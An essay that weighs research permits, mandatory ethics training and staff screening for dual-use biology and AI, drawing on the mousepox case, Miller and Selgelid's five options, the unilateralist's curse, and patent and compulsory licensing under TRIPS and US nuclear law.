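# Licensing, Ethics Training and Staff Screening as Controls on Dangerous AI Research

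## Where the three proposals come from and what they mean

Licensing, compulsory ethics training and staff screening are three ways of controlling research that could do serious harm if the wrong person got hold of it. Biologists, ethicists and governments debated all three for laboratories handling deadly germs in the 2000s, after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States made bioterrorism seem a real prospect. Since about 2018, other writers have asked whether similar controls would suit artificial intelligence (AI). Under a licensing scheme, only approved laboratories or companies may do the most dangerous work. Compulsory training is meant to make sure that researchers understand how others could misuse their work. Screening is meant to keep dangerous people away from such work, and it combines psychological tests or interviews with background checks on matters such as identity, convictions,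 employment, finances and foreign ties.

### The mousepox experiment

Work of this sort is called dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose whose results or materials someone could also use to cause serious harm. The standard example is an experiment that a group of Australian scientists described in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001. They were trying to make a virus that would spread among mice and leave them sterile, as a way to fight the mouse plagues that parts of Australia suffer from time to time. They spliced a single foreign gene, interleukin-4, which helps regulate the immune system, into a mild mousepox virus. They accidentally created a virus that killed mice, including vaccinated mice and mice with a natural resistance to mousepox.

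The philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) argue in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* that the same gene might make smallpox deadlier and help it overcome vaccination, which they call the only defence against the disease. Standard microbiology textbooks described the technique, and it needed no unusual equipment. The main obstacle to copying it was obtaining smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two secure facilities.

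Nobody on the Australian team meant any harm. The worry was that someone else, such as a terrorist group, might read the article and try the same thing on smallpox. A background check on the team would presumably have found nothing, and because the result was an accident, an official reading their research proposal might have found no cause for concern either. Williams-Jones (2026) argues more generally in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, a commentary whose scope includes AI, that focusing on researchers' intentions misses the risks that arise later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

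The scope of the term "dual use" is less settled. Export-control law uses it for goods with both civil and military applications. That is different from having both good and bad uses, since a military project can be purely protective and a civilian one can be vicious. Miller and Selgelid imagine a drug supplier who releases a pathogen in order to sell the cure. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that if the term covered anything with a good and a bad use, it would include kitchen knives. They suggest it could be narrowed by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Hähnel, in *Conceptualizing dual use*, asks the more basic question of whether dual use is a property of technologies at all, or a problem of research ethics, or a precondition for certain trade-offs.

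Biologists avoided much of this problem by making a list. In 2004 the US National Research Council named seven "experiments of concern", including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. Miller and Selgelid add four more, including any experiment with the smallpox virus. Such a list gives regulators something definite to base a rule on, though it may be arbitrary in borderline cases.

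### Six decisions

Miller and Selgelid then set out six decisions that a society has to make about such experiments:

1. Who decides whether an experiment is permissible: the researcher, the host institution, an independent authority or the government?
2. Should there be binding rules on the physical security of samples, equipment and laboratories?
3. Should there be mandatory licensing of dual-use technologies, techniques, DNA synthesisers and pathogen samples?
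4. Should researchers and other staff have to undergo education or training?
5. Should anyone check the researchers themselves?
6. May researchers publish their findings freely, or should someone restrict or censor them?

They discuss licensing briefly, mostly through questions. Only certain laboratories, public or private, would have permission to do research with certain dual-use technologies. Their examples are laboratories that genetically engineer pox viruses, which would have the means to make an altered smallpox, and influenza laboratories that could rebuild the 1918 pandemic strain from published information. They regard a licensing authority as a significant addition to the available safeguards. But they ask whether it would presume in favour of applicants and refuse only those who plainly cannot run a safe and secure laboratory, whether it would publish its criteria, and whether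 the government could overrule it. An authority with unlimited discretion could license only government research centres, which would end academic freedom in the field without banning any experiment.

Miller and Selgelid are firmer about training. They conclude that the harm experiments of concern could do justifies some mandatory education or training. At a minimum, laboratory workers need to learn how to store and transport pathogens and control access to them, and journal editors need to know what a dual-use finding is. Government has to make sure that minimal programmes exist, even if somebody else runs them. The two leave most of the content open, but suggest that people in biodefence study the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and that people who work with pox viruses study the history of smallpox. Much of this is security instruction rather than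 teaching in moral reasoning, and the difference matters for testing whether the training works.

Miller and Selgelid also concede that no course will turn scientists into security experts. The danger of the mousepox article depended largely on how easily terrorists could obtain smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet weapons stocks. Governments keep those details secret, so even a well-trained virologist would have had to guess.

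Miller and Selgelid use "personnel security" to mean background checks and screening for a history of mental illness or for ties to extremist groups. They call it prudent and morally required to deny a researcher with a diagnosis of psychopathy, or a known member of a terrorist organisation, access to virulent pathogens. But they consider it an unwarranted intrusion for government officials to pry into the lives of ordinary biology students. They tentatively propose security checks for people who work in licensed laboratories and, absent special considerations, for no other research staff. Both of their examples of people to exclude are easy cases, because somebody has already made the diagnosis or established the membership. The passage does not discuss the harder case of a dangerous person whom nobody has yet identified.

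The suggestion about licensed laboratories ties screening to licensing, because whoever decides which laboratories need a licence also decides whose past gets examined. A broad licensing scheme therefore brings broad vetting with it. Miller and Selgelid combine their answers into five increasingly strict packages, and the mildest one that makes licensing compulsory also makes training and personnel checks compulsory. Under that package, institutional biosafety committees (panels that review risky experiments inside a university or company) would have duties in training and in ensuring that laboratories meet the licensing authority's terms.

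### From germs to language models

The three proposals reached AI separately. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI and how AI differs from those fields. A practical case followed within a year. OpenAI feared that people would use its text generator, GPT-2, to produce disinformation cheaply, so it released the model in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. Before the last step, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of the largest version.

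Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, uses this and other cases to argue that AI researchers should have the debate about dangerous knowledge that biologists and nuclear physicists have already had. He adapts a scheme by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker into a table of thirteen measures, from legal regulation to codes of conduct, and lists a likely side effect of each. For example, mandatory registration may drive some research into secrecy, and risk education may empower malicious people. Staff vetting is not among the thirteen measures. It is also not among the approaches that *Thorny Roses* (2023) discusses for research on language technology, which are a framework for forbidden knowledge, ethics review boards, education of researchers, and guidelines or checklists.

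Grinbaum and Adomaitis borrow most literally from biology. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US advisory panel, adopted seven categories of "dual use research of concern". Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite each one for large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and generate more of it. The category for research that disrupts immunity becomes one for models that outpace countermeasures such as fact-checking tools and watermarks. A change in a germ's "host range" becomes a fall in cost that lets a wider range of people misuse a model. Greater susceptibility of the host population becomes society's growing reliance on AI-generated content.

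Some of these categories translate poorly from biology to AI. The biological versions cover particular experiments and exclude most of biology, while the AI versions describe almost any capable language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on such models, in general, counts as dual-use research of concern. A permit scheme built on their categories would cover most of the field, but they do not recommend one, nor do they recommend compulsory courses or staff checks. They recommend tests for misuse, independent testers, better training data, watermarks and norms for sharing responsibility, and they add that the classification need not lead to rigid regulation.

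Later writers have mostly proposed similarly mild measures. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that controls have to come early in research because AI is so hard to govern, and stresses self-governance, checklists, pre-registration (setting down a study's plan before starting it) and research ethics committees modelled on those in medicine. Krauel and Frewer (2024), in *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, count raising awareness among the simplest steps, but also think it is time to consider a new intergovernmental agency to monitor research. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, argues for starting with education because people who work on civilian AI often do not know what risks their work could pose to international peace and security.

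Writers in this literature readily adopted education from biology, but they adopted official permission only in part and staff screening hardly at all. The difference may reflect who these writers were, mainly ethicists and AI researchers, more than the merits of each control.

### Where the analogy with pathogens is weak

Miller and Selgelid's licensing list consists mostly of things one can lock up or count, such as pathogen samples and DNA synthesisers. Software is different because, as Hagendorff observes, anyone can copy digital information at almost no cost and send it on with few or no traces. He infers that export controls, reporting duties and other mandatory rules are very difficult to enforce. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that language models have become cheap to reproduce, and cite Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built in 2023. But the Stanford group started from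 a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense, so Alpaca is evidence only of how cheaply people can adapt a model once they have its weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training; whoever copies them has the model). Training one of the largest models from scratch takes great quantities of specialised chips, which a regulator can count.

Easy copying also changes the risk from insiders, people with authorised access who could steal, leak, sabotage or misuse what they work on. A thief in a pathogen laboratory has to carry out a sample, keep it alive and know what to do with it, whereas a thief in an AI company may only have to copy files. The argument for screening staff could therefore be stronger for AI than for biology, though the ethicists who applied the framework to AI paid screening little attention.

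American rules on dual-use biology work largely through government funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that funding conditions do not reach the major developers of language models, which rely on private money. They conclude that any such framework lacks "teeth" in AI, all the more so because one country's rules do not bind developers in another. Biology has the same problems to a lesser degree. Miller and Selgelid already worried in 2007 that companies keep discoveries secret, put profit first and escape the ethics committees that oversee university research, and that gene-synthesis work was moving to countries where reporting rules would be harder to enforce. But their scheme relies heavily on university committees, and AI companies would have to build an equivalent or leave the job to a regulator.

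AI methods are also unusually general. An official can write "genetic engineering of pox viruses" into a regulation and expect virologists to know whether they are doing it. Machine learning has so many applications that Hagendorff thinks it misguided to restrict foundational research in the field. He thinks restrictions could at most cover narrow applied areas such as synthetic media, and he finds even that problematic for scientific freedom. Generality also makes the benefits hard to weigh, since nobody designs a language model for a single purpose. It matters little that germs occur in nature while people make AI systems, because scientists can also make new germs. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite the bird-flu experiments published in 2012, in which scientists engineered airborne strains that had not existed before.

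### Three things called a licence

The word "licence" can also cause confusion when the proposal is applied to AI. Miller and Selgelid describe a research permit, which a laboratory, company or person must hold before doing a given kind of research. Anyone who works without one breaks the rules, regardless of who invented the technique. Their passage on licensing does not mention patents, which come up elsewhere in their paper, in a remark on American secrecy law. They explain that the US government can normally classify research only if it funded the work, with exceptions for nuclear discoveries that have weapons implications and for information related to patent applications.

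A patent is a time-limited legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The state grants it in return for publication of how the invention works. In a consultation on AI and patents, the UK government lists publication as one of the two main ways patents encourage invention, because others can learn of the advance and then develop it or work around it. A patent licence is the patent owner's permission to use the invention, usually with conditions. The owner generally chooses the conditions and may refuse to license anyone.

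"Mandatory licensing", the phrase in Miller and Selgelid's paper, means only that a laboratory must get a permit. It is easy to confuse with compulsory licensing in patent law, where the state lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Governments have mostly used compulsory licences to widen access, to medicines for example. Applying one to a dangerous technique would tend to widen access to that technique, which is the opposite of what Miller and Selgelid intended.

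Miller and Selgelid did not propose a patent scheme, though "licensing dangerous technologies" can be read as one. Under such a scheme, anyone who wanted to use a patented AI invention with dangerous applications would need a patent licence, and the law would require the patent owner to include safety conditions in it. The most similar ideas are voluntary. Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, describes how debate in biotechnology has moved from the morality exception, which lets a patent office refuse a patent on moral grounds, to "ethical licenses" on patents. Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) suggests using intellectual property to make AI standards enforceable, on the model of Creative Commons licences, which let a photographer allow reprints for non-commercial use only.

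Two forum posts come closer to the patent idea. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* suggests that a researcher who designs a technique that makes AI more dangerous should patent it to keep others from using it. *How to Troll for Good* pairs that tactic with copyleft, a kind of licence whose conditions pass on to every later version of a work. All of these schemes depend on an owner who wants to restrict use, so a mandatory version would need a statute that requires the restriction. It would also have to combine two bodies of law with opposite aims. *Owning the Code, Losing Control* (Azman, 2025) says that intellectual property law promotes publication and licensing, while security regulation imposes secrecy and containment. By the time anyone applies for a licence to use a patented invention, its owner has normally already published how it works.

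## The moral case for and against compulsion

Researchers who believe an experiment is safe can normally go ahead with it. All three controls would limit that freedom by requiring researchers to get a permit, take a course or undergo a background check. Miller and Selgelid value knowledge and freedom of inquiry for their own sake, so they start by presuming that research should be allowed. In their view, supporters of compulsion must justify it.

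### The argument for compulsion

Their own case for it has roughly five steps:

1. Some research could give other people the means to kill on a huge scale.
2. Researchers are poor judges of that risk, because they are not security experts and cannot see classified information.
3. Researchers gain from going ahead and publishing, which biases them.
4. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens' lives, and the right to life outweighs freedom of inquiry when the danger is grave and close.
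5. Governments should therefore impose controls and not rely on researchers to restrain themselves.

This rests on a moral principle that Miller spelled out later, in a chapter for Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). His "no means to harm" principle holds that people should not foreseeably give others the means to deliberately do great harm, even if they intend no harm themselves. The principle assumes that the recipients would do the harm if they had the chance. It also has exceptions. For example, it is presumably acceptable to give guns to the police. Someone therefore has to estimate how likely misuse is in each case, and much of the argument is about who that should be.

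It is plausible that scientists judge security risks badly, as the mousepox case suggests. But Miller and Selgelid accept that governments could give security advice to the scientists who review experiments, as far as secrecy allows. Scientists' ignorance is therefore at least as good a reason to advise them as to compel them. On publication, two American bodies put more trust in scientists' judgment. The National Research Council recommended in 2004 that scientists govern themselves, and the American Medical Association said that physician-researchers were arguably best placed to foresee misuse of their work.

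There is also evidence that experts are too sure of themselves. In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the psychologist Michael Smithson reports a common finding that when people forecast a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. This is true of both novices and experts, so there is little reason to think that officials on a licensing board would do better.

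Bias affects both researchers and governments. Academics need publications, and companies want profits. But Miller and Selgelid also suspect that governments by nature put too much weight on security and try to extend their control. Their historical examples of scientists who could not govern themselves are Nazi experiments on human subjects and the Tuskegee study of syphilis, which the US Public Health Service ran from 1932 to 1972. Both were also appalling abuses by governments, so they are weak evidence for moving decisions from scientists to the state.

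The appeal to the right to life is strongest in an extreme case. If publishing a recipe would probably start an artificial pandemic, hardly anyone would defend the author's freedom to publish it. But a permit scheme also covers work that may turn out to be harmless, and most of the people it restricts pose no clear and present danger to anyone. Miller and Selgelid extend the argument to such work by saying that governments must also take reasonable preventive measures. That seems right, but whether a measure is reasonable depends on the burden it imposes and how much danger it removes.

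*The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) describes this dispute in Germany. The German Ethics Council recommended national legislation, while the National Academy of Sciences and the German Research Foundation preferred scientific self-control, with a wider role for research ethics committees. Salloch concludes that professional self-governance falls short.

### The argument for freedom

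Miller and Selgelid call freedom of inquiry a human right, which takes the form of academic freedom in universities. Opponents of compulsion add a practical argument. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held in 1951 that scientists coordinate their work best when they choose their own problems and adjust to what others find, and that orders from above would destroy this cooperation. Defences against disease and bioterrorism may depend on the same freedom. During the dispute over the bird-flu experiments, the virologist Peter Palese argued that the most dangerous pathogens are the most important to study and that slowing science only makes the public more vulnerable. *From Cases to Capacity?* (Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout, 2014) contrasts his view with that of a researcher at a US national laboratory, who would accept slower progress in exchange for security.

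Replying to Polanyi, Miller points out that many scientists already lack this freedom, because managers or officials choose their projects and decide what to publish. He also warns that a hostile state can get ahead by reading everything open scientists publish while keeping its own work secret. Miller and Selgelid argue that corporate secrecy also casts doubt on the idea that science needs complete openness to progress.

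The public health benefit of a particular experiment is also easy to overstate. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, describes the many steps between a published flu study and a vaccinated population. Companies have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and health services have to store, distribute and administer it. If factories cannot produce enough doses, or the doses never reach the countries where a pandemic is most likely to start, the study's supposed benefit disappears. Critics of the bird-flu work also doubted that a natural pandemic strain would carry the same mutations as the laboratory one. Evans nevertheless regards freedom of inquiry as a presumptive reason to protect research, and thinks science is valuable apart from its uses.

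Another objection is that a licensing body could use its discretion over permits to silence research it dislikes. A government might also want dangerous research to go ahead but keep the findings secret, and Miller and Selgelid note that outsiders could then suspect it of developing weapons. Published criteria and independence from ministers would help, and constitutional protections for speech may set further limits. Scientists may also censor themselves. If an authority can forbid publication of finished work, researchers will tend to avoid the fields where a ban is most likely, including important ones.

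These objections apply mainly to permits and censorship. Miller and Selgelid describe the loss of autonomy from compulsory education as arguably a minor intrusion, and a course does not stop anyone from doing an experiment. Staff checks mostly threaten privacy, though they also stop anyone who fails one from continuing their research. Compulsory permits therefore need a much stronger moral justification than compulsory training.

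### Five options

The five packages that Miller and Selgelid build from their six decisions range from leaving researchers alone to full government control.

| Option | Permits | Training | Staff checks | Final say on risky experiments | Final say on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual autonomy | None | Left to researchers and laboratories | None | Researcher | Researcher and editor |
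| 2. Institutional control | None | Encouraged | None | University biosafety committee; companies and government centres decide for themselves | University researchers and editors; companies and government centres decide for themselves |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | As in option 2 | As in option 2 |
| 4. Independent authority | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Independent authority | Independent authority |
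| 5. Government control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Government | Government |

Miller and Selgelid reject option 1 because it does nothing about the danger, and option 5 because it gives too little weight to academic freedom and free communication. Option 2 makes physical security compulsory and outlaws dual-use research outside institutions. But they think that without permits and staff checks, dangerous materials will reach malicious people, and that busy institutions will skip a voluntary course. They say option 2 has no compensating advantage over option 3, but it does spare laboratory staff intrusive official checks, which Miller and Selgelid themselves regard as a threat to civil liberties when extended to biology students.

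Miller and Selgelid favour options 3 and 4 and see no decisive reason to prefer one over the other. Under option 3, an authority independent of government licenses laboratories, but committees inside institutions still decide which experiments to allow. Option 4 gives the final decision to a body of scientists, security experts and ethicists. Local committees would handle most cases and refer the hard ones to this body, and a legally binding code of conduct would oblige scientists to submit any experiment of concern. Miller and Selgelid admit that option 4 would cost money, reduce academic freedom and perhaps slow science.

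Their own argument seems to favour option 4. They justify compulsion by saying that scientists lack security expertise and have conflicts of interest, yet they concede that both problems would remain under option 3. *Cybersecurity, Ethics, Collective Responsibility*, a later book, applies a similar model to digital technology. It proposes compulsory licences for the largest social media platforms, with an independent statutory authority to judge whether they comply with the law on content.

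The five options do not help much in comparing the three controls, because options 3 to 5 include all three and options 1 and 2 make none compulsory. Someone who wants compulsory training without permits, or permits without psychological screening, has no option to choose. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends a different combination, with compulsory training for lead researchers, students and committee members, quick reviews for low-risk projects and fuller reviews for dangerous work.

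### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for joint decisions does not assume that anyone is selfish or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who each have the power to do something that affects everybody. Each person acts only if they believe it would do good overall. Their estimates contain random errors, so some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. If the action is harmful, one sufficiently optimistic person is enough for it to happen, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

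Suppose ten laboratories could each do a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 40%. With fifty laboratories, it is 92%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each laboratory's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of laboratories.

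Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the scientists who built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch were another example. AI developers can be in the same position, as OpenAI was when two students published their own copy of GPT-2.

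Now suppose that three independent reviewers decide for all ten laboratories, that each reviewer also has a 5% chance of error, and that two of the three must approve. A dangerous experiment goes ahead if exactly two reviewers wrongly approve it (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or if all three do (0.05³). The total probability is about 0.7%.

Gatekeepers can also make the opposite mistake and block valuable work. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and compare it to the veto in the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member can stop a resolution. In the table below, each laboratory or reviewer is assumed to have a 5% chance of judging a dangerous experiment safe and a 5% chance of judging a valuable one too dangerous.

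| Who decides | Dangerous experiment goes ahead | Valuable experiment never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten laboratories, each for itself | 40% | Almost 0% |
| One gatekeeper for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 0.01% | 14% |

Most of the reduction in danger comes from having one binding decision, even if a single person makes it. But that decision can also block valuable experiments, which are presumably far more common than dangerous ones. If ten of 1,000 proposed experiments are dangerous and the laboratories decide for themselves, about four of the dangerous ones will happen. A single gatekeeper cuts that to an average of about 0.5, but also blocks about 50 of the 990 valuable experiments. This tradeoff is excellent if the dangerous experiments could start a pandemic, but poor if they would cause only minor harm.

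The figure of 0.7% depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, three reviewers are no better than one and the figure rises to 5%. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, it is about 2.9%. Similarly, three reviewers who each wrongly reject 30% of valuable work will together reject about 22% of it if they judge independently, but 30% if they always make the same mistakes. The case for central review is also weaker if the laboratories make the same mistakes, because ten laboratories that always agree are no more dangerous than one.

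Real reviewers often share the same information. In the bird-flu case, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the US panel that reviewed the two papers, first recommended withholding some details. In 2012 it backed full publication of the revised papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. According to Edwards and colleagues, one dissenting member complained that the second decision relied on an inadequate threat assessment. If he was right, more votes would not have helped, since all the members had relied on the same poor assessment. The result also depended on the voting rule, because the board would not have backed the second paper if it had required unanimity.

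National permit schemes have a further weakness. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that if every country defers to its own laws, the problem recurs among countries, and the most permissive one decides. If ten countries each have an independent three-person panel, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous experiment is about 7%. That is much lower than 40%, but ten times the figure for a single panel.

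None of this shows that the state must step in. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a moral norm, the "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing information, demanding stronger evidence before they act or deferring to the group. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they had discussed the risks. They met at Asilomar the following year and settled on guidelines. But a voluntary pause works only if everybody respects it, which becomes less likely as the number of laboratories grows.

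Critics of conformity say that progress has often come from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might include outsiders as well as the people able to act. They also concede that more conformity could make things worse in a field that already discourages independent action.

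The unilateralist's curse is mainly an argument for licensing, because a licensing authority makes one decision for every laboratory. Ethics training could help by making each laboratory less prone to error. If it cut each laboratory's chance of a mistake from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one of ten laboratories makes a mistake would fall from 40% to 18%. Staff screening would do little, because the people in the model all mean well.

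### Individual dilemmas and collective responsibility

Edwards and his co-authors think the question discussed so far, who should approve or refuse a particular experiment, is too narrow. They object to the habit of treating dual use as a series of ethical dilemmas for scientists, and they quote Miller and Selgelid's definition as an example. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) still takes this approach, asking researchers to balance the pursuit of knowledge against the responsibility to avoid harm.

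Part of the objection is that scientists rarely experience any such dilemma. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird-flu projects, had followed the Dutch rules and said afterwards that the research should have been done and published. Flu researchers suspended their work only after the US advisory board intervened and a political row began. The other part is that reviewing experiments one at a time leaves out larger questions, such as whether anyone should fund a line of research and how many laboratories should pursue it. Funding, career pressures and laboratory culture shape what scientists do long before a committee sees a proposal.

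The second point is more convincing. A scientist can face a moral conflict without noticing it, which is a reason for training. Edwards and his co-authors themselves accept that talk of dilemmas is useful in teaching.

Miller developed a similar view at about the same time. His chapter for Rappert and Selgelid treats science as joint action, in which many people contribute to an end that none could reach alone, and argues that responsibility for preventing misuse is therefore collective. Each individual is still responsible. If five men each stab a sixth and he dies, each is fully responsible, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. However, responsibility can diminish when someone else does the harm, and it may disappear when the harm is unlikely, lies far in the future and depends on the choices of many other people. That exception could cover a good deal of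 basic research in machine learning.

Miller also explains why responsible people may fail to act responsibly. A company that gives up a dangerous experiment may lose out to a less scrupulous competitor. Universities compete for status and grants, and governments hesitate to restrict industries that compete with foreign ones. A rule that binds every company lets the cautious ones hold back without giving their competitors an advantage. This may be the best moral argument for compulsion, because it does not assume that officials are wiser than scientists. The same reasoning implies that national rules may be too weak, since each government has its own industry to protect. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), Miller extends the idea of collective responsibility to the chemical and nuclear industries and to cyber-technology.

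If responsibility is collective, no single control has to be enough on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross developed the idea of a "web of prevention" after launching a 2002 appeal about biological weapons. Edwards and his colleagues describe the web as including educating scientists, securing laboratories, controlling exports, keeping state biodefence programmes open to scrutiny and developing ways to trace an attack to its source. Evans would add changes to research funding and better disease surveillance. He doubts that professional codes, export controls or secrecy can do much once amateurs can do the work, and mentions three Americans arrested in the first half of 2014 for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Neither laboratory permits nor staff screening would have covered people like them.

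When everyone shares a responsibility, it can easily happen that nobody acts on it. Williams-Jones therefore asks who is in a position to notice a risk at each stage of research, and whether they are able and willing to act. He wants stricter oversight where the risks are greater, but warns that broad restrictions can protect institutions more than they protect researchers or the public. He adds that treating dual use as an accusation tends to silence the researchers whose concerns an institution needs to hear.

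## Requiring licences for patented AI inventions

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to have one binding decision about who may use a dangerous technique. A patent could provide that decision, although several basic rules of patent law make it harder to contain a technique this way. A patent's owner can refuse everyone else in the country permission to use the technique for about twenty years. Courts already enforce such refusals, so the state would not have to build a licensing authority from scratch.

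### What a patent gives its owner

Most countries follow the minimum rules in TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty of the World Trade Organization, or WTO. A patent typically goes through five stages:

1. The inventor files an application, which has to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out.
2. The patent office publishes the application, usually 18 months after the first filing and often before it has decided whether to grant a patent.
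3. An examiner checks that the invention is new, is not obvious and is of a kind that people can patent.
4. Once the office grants the patent, the owner can sue anyone in that country who makes, uses, sells or imports the invention without permission.
5. The patent expires, normally twenty years after filing, and everyone may use the invention.

In the United States, inventors who do not plan to file abroad can ask the patent office to delay publishing their application until it grants the patent.

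A patent does not give its owner official permission to use the invention. A company with a patent on a new drug, for example, still needs a regulator's approval to sell it. An owner also does not need a patent licence for its own invention, so a rule requiring patent licences would bind everyone except the company that invented the dangerous technique. No police force looks for infringers, so the owner has to notice the infringement, decide to sue and pay for the lawsuit.

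A patent licence for a dangerous AI technique could limit what the technique is used for, require safety tests before a release, set security standards for model weights, give outside auditors access and forbid the licensee to pass the technique on. If the licensee broke these terms, the patent owner could end the licence, and any further use would infringe the patent.

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, used terms of this kind in 2016, when it licensed its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto. The licence barred Monsanto from using CRISPR to make gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), sterile seeds or tobacco for smoking. So a patent owner can impose ethical limits on a large company. But this was an easy case, because Monsanto wanted CRISPR mainly for ordinary crops and so probably gave up little, and because the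 Broad would have known whom to sue.

### Who would choose the users

Suppose a law barred the owners of certain AI patents from licensing users the state had not vetted. A company that wanted to use a patented technique would have to pass a government check and then negotiate with the owner. But an owner that wanted its method to spread could defeat this scheme by not suing unlicensed users, since nobody else would normally have the right to sue them. To close that gap, the state would have to penalise unlicensed users itself and extend the rules to the owner's own work. It would then be running a research permit scheme, and the patent would add little except a negotiation with the owner.

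The TRIPS treaty is another obstacle. It gives patent owners the right to license their patents and prohibits discrimination in patent rights by field of technology. A law that restricted only AI patents might therefore lead to a trade dispute, though TRIPS allows limited exceptions.

A government could instead refuse to grant patents on dangerous AI inventions. TRIPS permits this where a country needs to prevent an invention's commercial use to protect public order, morality or human life. But without a patent owner to object, everyone would be free to use the technique, so refusing a patent makes sense only alongside a separate prohibition.

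Leaving the choice to the owner needs no new law, but it depends on the owner's motives. OpenAI's patent policy is a weak version of this approach. Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* reports that the company pledged in October 2024 to use its patents only defensively, as long as others do not threaten it with claims or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB complains in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that the exceptions are very broad. That breadth may be good for safety, since OpenAI could sue somebody who used its methods to defraud its users, but the pledge does not mention harm to anyone else. OpenAI also has few patents. According to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a July 2026 analysis by the UN's intellectual property agency, it held 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025,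 mostly on product features such as image generation and text editing.

Compulsory licences widen access to an invention, and Article 31 of TRIPS leaves no way to use them to contain it. The state must consider each case on its merits, and the patent owner must receive adequate payment. The proposed user must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable terms first, though the state can waive this in an emergency. The licence must be non-exclusive, so it adds a user without removing any existing ones. An amendment to the treaty lets countries make medicines under compulsory licence and export them to countries that need them.

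A compulsory licence can override an owner who refused to license an invention for safety reasons. If a company refused to license a crucial AI patent to rivals it thought careless, the rivals would probably complain that it was protecting a monopoly. Article 31 makes compulsory licensing easier when a court or agency has found anti-competitive behaviour. Governments can also use patented inventions without the owner's permission. In the United States, a patent owner cannot stop the federal government or its contractors from using an invention and can only claim compensation, so an owner with moral objections could not keep a technique from the military.

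Compulsory licensing could make AI safer in one way. If a company patented a good method of detecting misuse and charged too much for it, the state could make the method available to every developer. The power is narrower for AI chips, because TRIPS allows compulsory licences on semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive practices.

### How American nuclear law treated patents

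The closest precedent for combining patents with official permission is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Only people who held a permit for nuclear work, had applied for one or had some other authorisation under the Act could ask for a compulsory patent licence. They had to state how they planned to use the invention and how they had tried to get a licence from its owner. The Atomic Energy Commission then held a hearing within 60 days.

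The Commission had to grant the licence if it found that the invention was of primary importance to nuclear energy, that the applicant needed it for work that served the Act's purposes, and that the owner would not license it on reasonable terms. The owner received a royalty, but no court could order the licensee to stop using the invention.

The permit therefore determined who could do nuclear work, and the compulsory licence prevented patent owners from blocking permit holders. Under the Act, a patent licence from the Commission does not waive any of the Act's other requirements. The compulsory licensing procedure covers only patents applied for before September 1979, so it is now of historical interest.

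The original Act of 1946 went further by automatically giving anyone who held the relevant permit a licence under every patent that the Commission had declared to be in the public interest, according to the copy on the US National Security Agency (NSA) website. It also cancelled patent rights, with compensation, to the extent that people used the inventions in certain nuclear research. Congress evidently saw patents as a possible hindrance to approved research, not as a way to keep unapproved people out.

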